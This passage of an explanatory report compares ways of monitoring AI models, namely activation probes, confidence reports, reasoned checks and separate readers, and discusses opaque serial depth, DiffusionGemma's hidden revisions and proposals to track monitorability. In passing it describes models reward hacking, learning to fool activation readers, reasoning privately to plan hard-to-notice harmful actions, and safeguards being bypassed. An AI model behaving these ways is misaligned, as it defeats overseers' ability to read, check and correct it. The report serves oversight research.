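| Separate reader | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 s |

The written report has no more serial depth than the head just after the answer, because the model can process the whole request in a single pass. Only the reasoned check adds many steps, and it increases the user's wait from 4 seconds to 10. The separate reader could also be a simple probe, which would use as little compute as a head but add almost no depth.

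### What each monitor can miss

A head on middle layers can run while the model is still generating the answer. If it detects a problem at token 20, the system can stop without generating the other 180 tokens. But the head can't read anything the model computes above layer 30, so it can miss a late result, as the checking layers did in the experiments on single-digit sums. It also reads the vector before the model has chosen the next token, so it can react to a wrong word only on the next pass.

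Placing the monitor just after the answer lets the model use all its layers to produce the answer. But in Gemma 4, activations at that position predicted whether the model would stand by its answer much better than whether the answer was right. A single score for 200 tokens also can't show which sentence is wrong, and users who read the answer as it is generated will see that sentence before the score arrives.

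A written confidence report needs no access to the activations, so it also works for customers who use a model over the internet. Its weak point is converting the internal estimate into a written number. Models tend to repeat a few high values, and Alves and Vermeersch found that Gemma 2's stated confidence was much less useful than a head for detecting errors.

A reasoned check can redo a long calculation or work through a rival answer, which the other monitors can't do. It works mainly from the text, so it may have to recompute anything the model didn't write down, such as a close second choice. The model may also repeat its mistake, or write a one-sided argument that makes it more confident in a wrong answer.

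A separate reader can combine activations from many layers and positions, and its layers can't make the model's answers worse. The operator controls it, which is useful if the model's reports about itself might be misleading. However, developers may have to retrain it whenever they change the model. If they reward the model based on the reader's output, the model may learn to produce activations that the reader misreads.

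### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, a method from Cohere Labs, trains a model to write two confidence reports, one before it starts to reason and one after it has answered. In the 60-layer example, the early report would come from a single pass over the question. A system could use it to send a question the model is unlikely to answer correctly to a person or a larger model, before the model takes 4 seconds to answer. The late report can also draw on the reasoning and the answer.

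During training, the model writes several responses to each question. Let s be the share of these responses that are right, and let c be 1 if a particular response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for that response is

c + f + [1 − (early confidence − s)²] + [1 − (late confidence − c)²]

where f is 1 if the response follows the required format.

Suppose six of eight responses are right, and all eight state an early confidence of 0.95. Each earns 1 − (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.96 for that report. Training compares each response with the others in its group, so identical rewards provide no training signal, even though 0.95 is too high. A late confidence of 0.95 gives a much stronger signal because it earns 0.9975 in a right response and 0.0975 in a wrong one.

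When the researchers trained everything together from the start, the early confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, so they began by training only the early report and the format. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

The table shows results on mathematics problems for CALIBER's late report and for simpler training methods.

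| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Early report only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Late report only (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

In the larger model, the early report alone was almost perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The weak training signal is a more likely reason than a lack of information. A lack of information can't fully explain the result, because Kale's probes could partly predict success on mathematics problems before the answer.

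Adding the early report clearly improved the smaller model's late report. In the larger model, RLCR separated right from wrong answers slightly better than CALIBER. CALIBER's accuracy was lower than that of training on right answers only, by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 points in the larger one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also swapped the two targets, so that the early report predicted the individual answer and the late one predicted the share of right responses. On the mathematics problems, this raised the larger model's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered the smaller model's. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, the swap worsened calibration for both models.

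On those unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's late confidence averaged 5.0 points higher than its early confidence when its answer was right, and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. These changes were in the right direction but small, given that the model had reasoned through the question and answered it in between.

### Monitors that developers already run

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built activation monitors to catch people who misuse a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both systems start with a probe that needs little compute and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all the layers, classify the request together with the reply, and are built to detect help with weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, classify only the request, and are built to detect cyberattacks.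 Known tricks for getting past safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

A reasoned check could also run only on the answers that a head flags. If the head flagged 50 of every 1,000 answers, the check would add an average of 16 tokens and 0.3 seconds per answer instead of 321 tokens and 6 seconds. But it would miss errors in the answers that the head didn't flag.

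Other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats on a task to get a high score and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is developing them partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor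 than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to make such translations. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. If the second model succeeds, the description must have contained much of the vector's information.

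A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, warn that a system trained hard enough to reproduce activations could turn its text into an arbitrary code for them. The descriptions would also use many tokens. If each took 100, describing the vectors at all 200 positions of the example answer would take 20,000, so an operator would have to choose a few positions.

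### Hidden depth and outside oversight

Giving the model itself more layers would let it check more before it writes anything, but would also let it do more reasoning that nobody can read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is one of the best sources of such evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

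The reasoned check in the example has a serial depth of 18,060 layers. Its opaque serial depth, the longest stretch of computation without readable text, is 60. If the model fed its top-layer vector back into the bottom layer instead of writing tokens, it would still have 18,060 layers for checking, but an overseer could read none of the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore want systems with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

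Memory can allow even more hidden steps of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that stores activations, reads them back in a later conversation, works on them and stores the result. The chain of steps grows with each use, and neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits it. A model could use these steps to check its answers, but the architecture would not stop it from using them for other reasoning.

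### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep or 1.1

Calculating opaque depth requires deciding what counts as readable. The result can depend heavily on that decision, as it does for Google's DiffusionGemma. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. After each revision, it passes the current tokens and one extra vector per position to the next. That vector is the average of the input vectors of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

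*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model Google based it on.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

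The highest figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

The researchers checked whether the extra vectors are readable by keeping only the information about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same or a nearby position. This supports the lower figure, although some tokens remained unexplained.

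DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 when a monitor read only the finished text. Engels and colleagues caution that its reasoning in these tests ran over many blocks. DiffusionGemma produces blocks from left to right, like an ordinary model, which may partly explain the result.

One of their examples shows a model using hidden steps to correct itself. They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give its answer first. After four revisions, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An ordinary model cannot change a token it has already written. The extra depth improved the answer, but the finished text showed neither the mistake nor its correction. In other cases, the model settled on a wrong answer early and kept it.

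### A measure for comparing architectures

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule for deciding what counts as readable. An intermediate output counts if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens without a human meaning.
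- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

The resulting measure, NLS depth, is the length of the longest path that avoids such outputs. The name is short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With a text of 131,072 tokens, the 60-layer model from the example has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. This is how different ways of giving it more steps would change the result:

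| Design | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 5,160 |
| Standard model with 300 tokens of written reasoning | 5,160 |
| All layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 300 hidden reasoning steps before the verdict | 1,550,000 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those for Gemma 3 or DiffusionGemma, because Sheffield and colleagues allow each step to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They recommend stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth and calculating both depths the same way.

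Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as deep because the vectors it passes on are not the kind of text it learned to imitate. Their rule is practical because developers can apply it before training a model. Engels and colleagues give a lower figure for the model's depth, based on what they could read in it after training. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods of reading a model can fully replace readable reasoning, and they expect the methods to work less well in larger models.

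NLS depth is a rough guide to what overseers can read. It stays the same even if a model's written reasoning becomes garbled during training. It also overstates the concern about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model whose high depth comes from long chains of very small operations.

No open model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They say greater depth may be why its reasoning is harder to monitor, but that the cause is unclear.

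Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily early on. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing staff, without seeing the architecture. Companies would also publish how they weigh performance against monitorability and let outsiders test whether their models can hide reasoning.

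### Whether to limit hidden depth

The case for a limit is that a standard transformer has to write down any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring this written reasoning a valuable but fragile form of oversight and ask developers to take it into account in their decisions. Redwood Research adds that a model able to reason at length in private could plan harmful actions carefully enough to make them hard to notice. Activation monitors might catch some of this planning, but Anthropic does not yet trust its own as a primary defence.

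The benefit for self-assessment is also uncertain. Extra loops improved calibration in Ouro's base models but worsened it in the versions trained to reason. Heads and probes have improved self-assessment without adding depth to the model. A developer who accepts more hidden reasoning to get better self-checks would therefore give up a working form of oversight for a benefit that depends on further training.

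The first argument for more depth is that it adds less delay than a reasoned check, which takes 6 seconds in the example. Running all 60 layers twice for every token would add about 4 seconds to the answer, and running them twice only for the final judgement would add 0.02 seconds. A second pass might also catch errors that a single pass checks for too early.

Supporters can also argue that hidden reasoning may still be monitorable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model writes its reasoning down. The results for DiffusionGemma also support this. Hidden reasoning can also improve under a fixed depth limit, because training improves what a model can do with the layers it has.

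*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes varying how much computation a model uses for each token so that it writes down more of its reasoning. The post argues that extensive reasoning training alone is unlikely to achieve this in a small model.

Developers can also give the monitor more depth without deepening the model that answers, by making the monitor a separate model that reads the answering model's activations. It can then have as many layers as its operator is willing to pay for. Sheffield and colleagues recommend leaving such interpretability tools out of a model's reported depth, because they are not used as general-purpose reasoners. That exception makes sense only while the monitor's own activations stay out of the answering model. If the monitor passed its vectors back, its layers would become part of the model's hidden reasoning, whereas an overseer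 could read a short written verdict.
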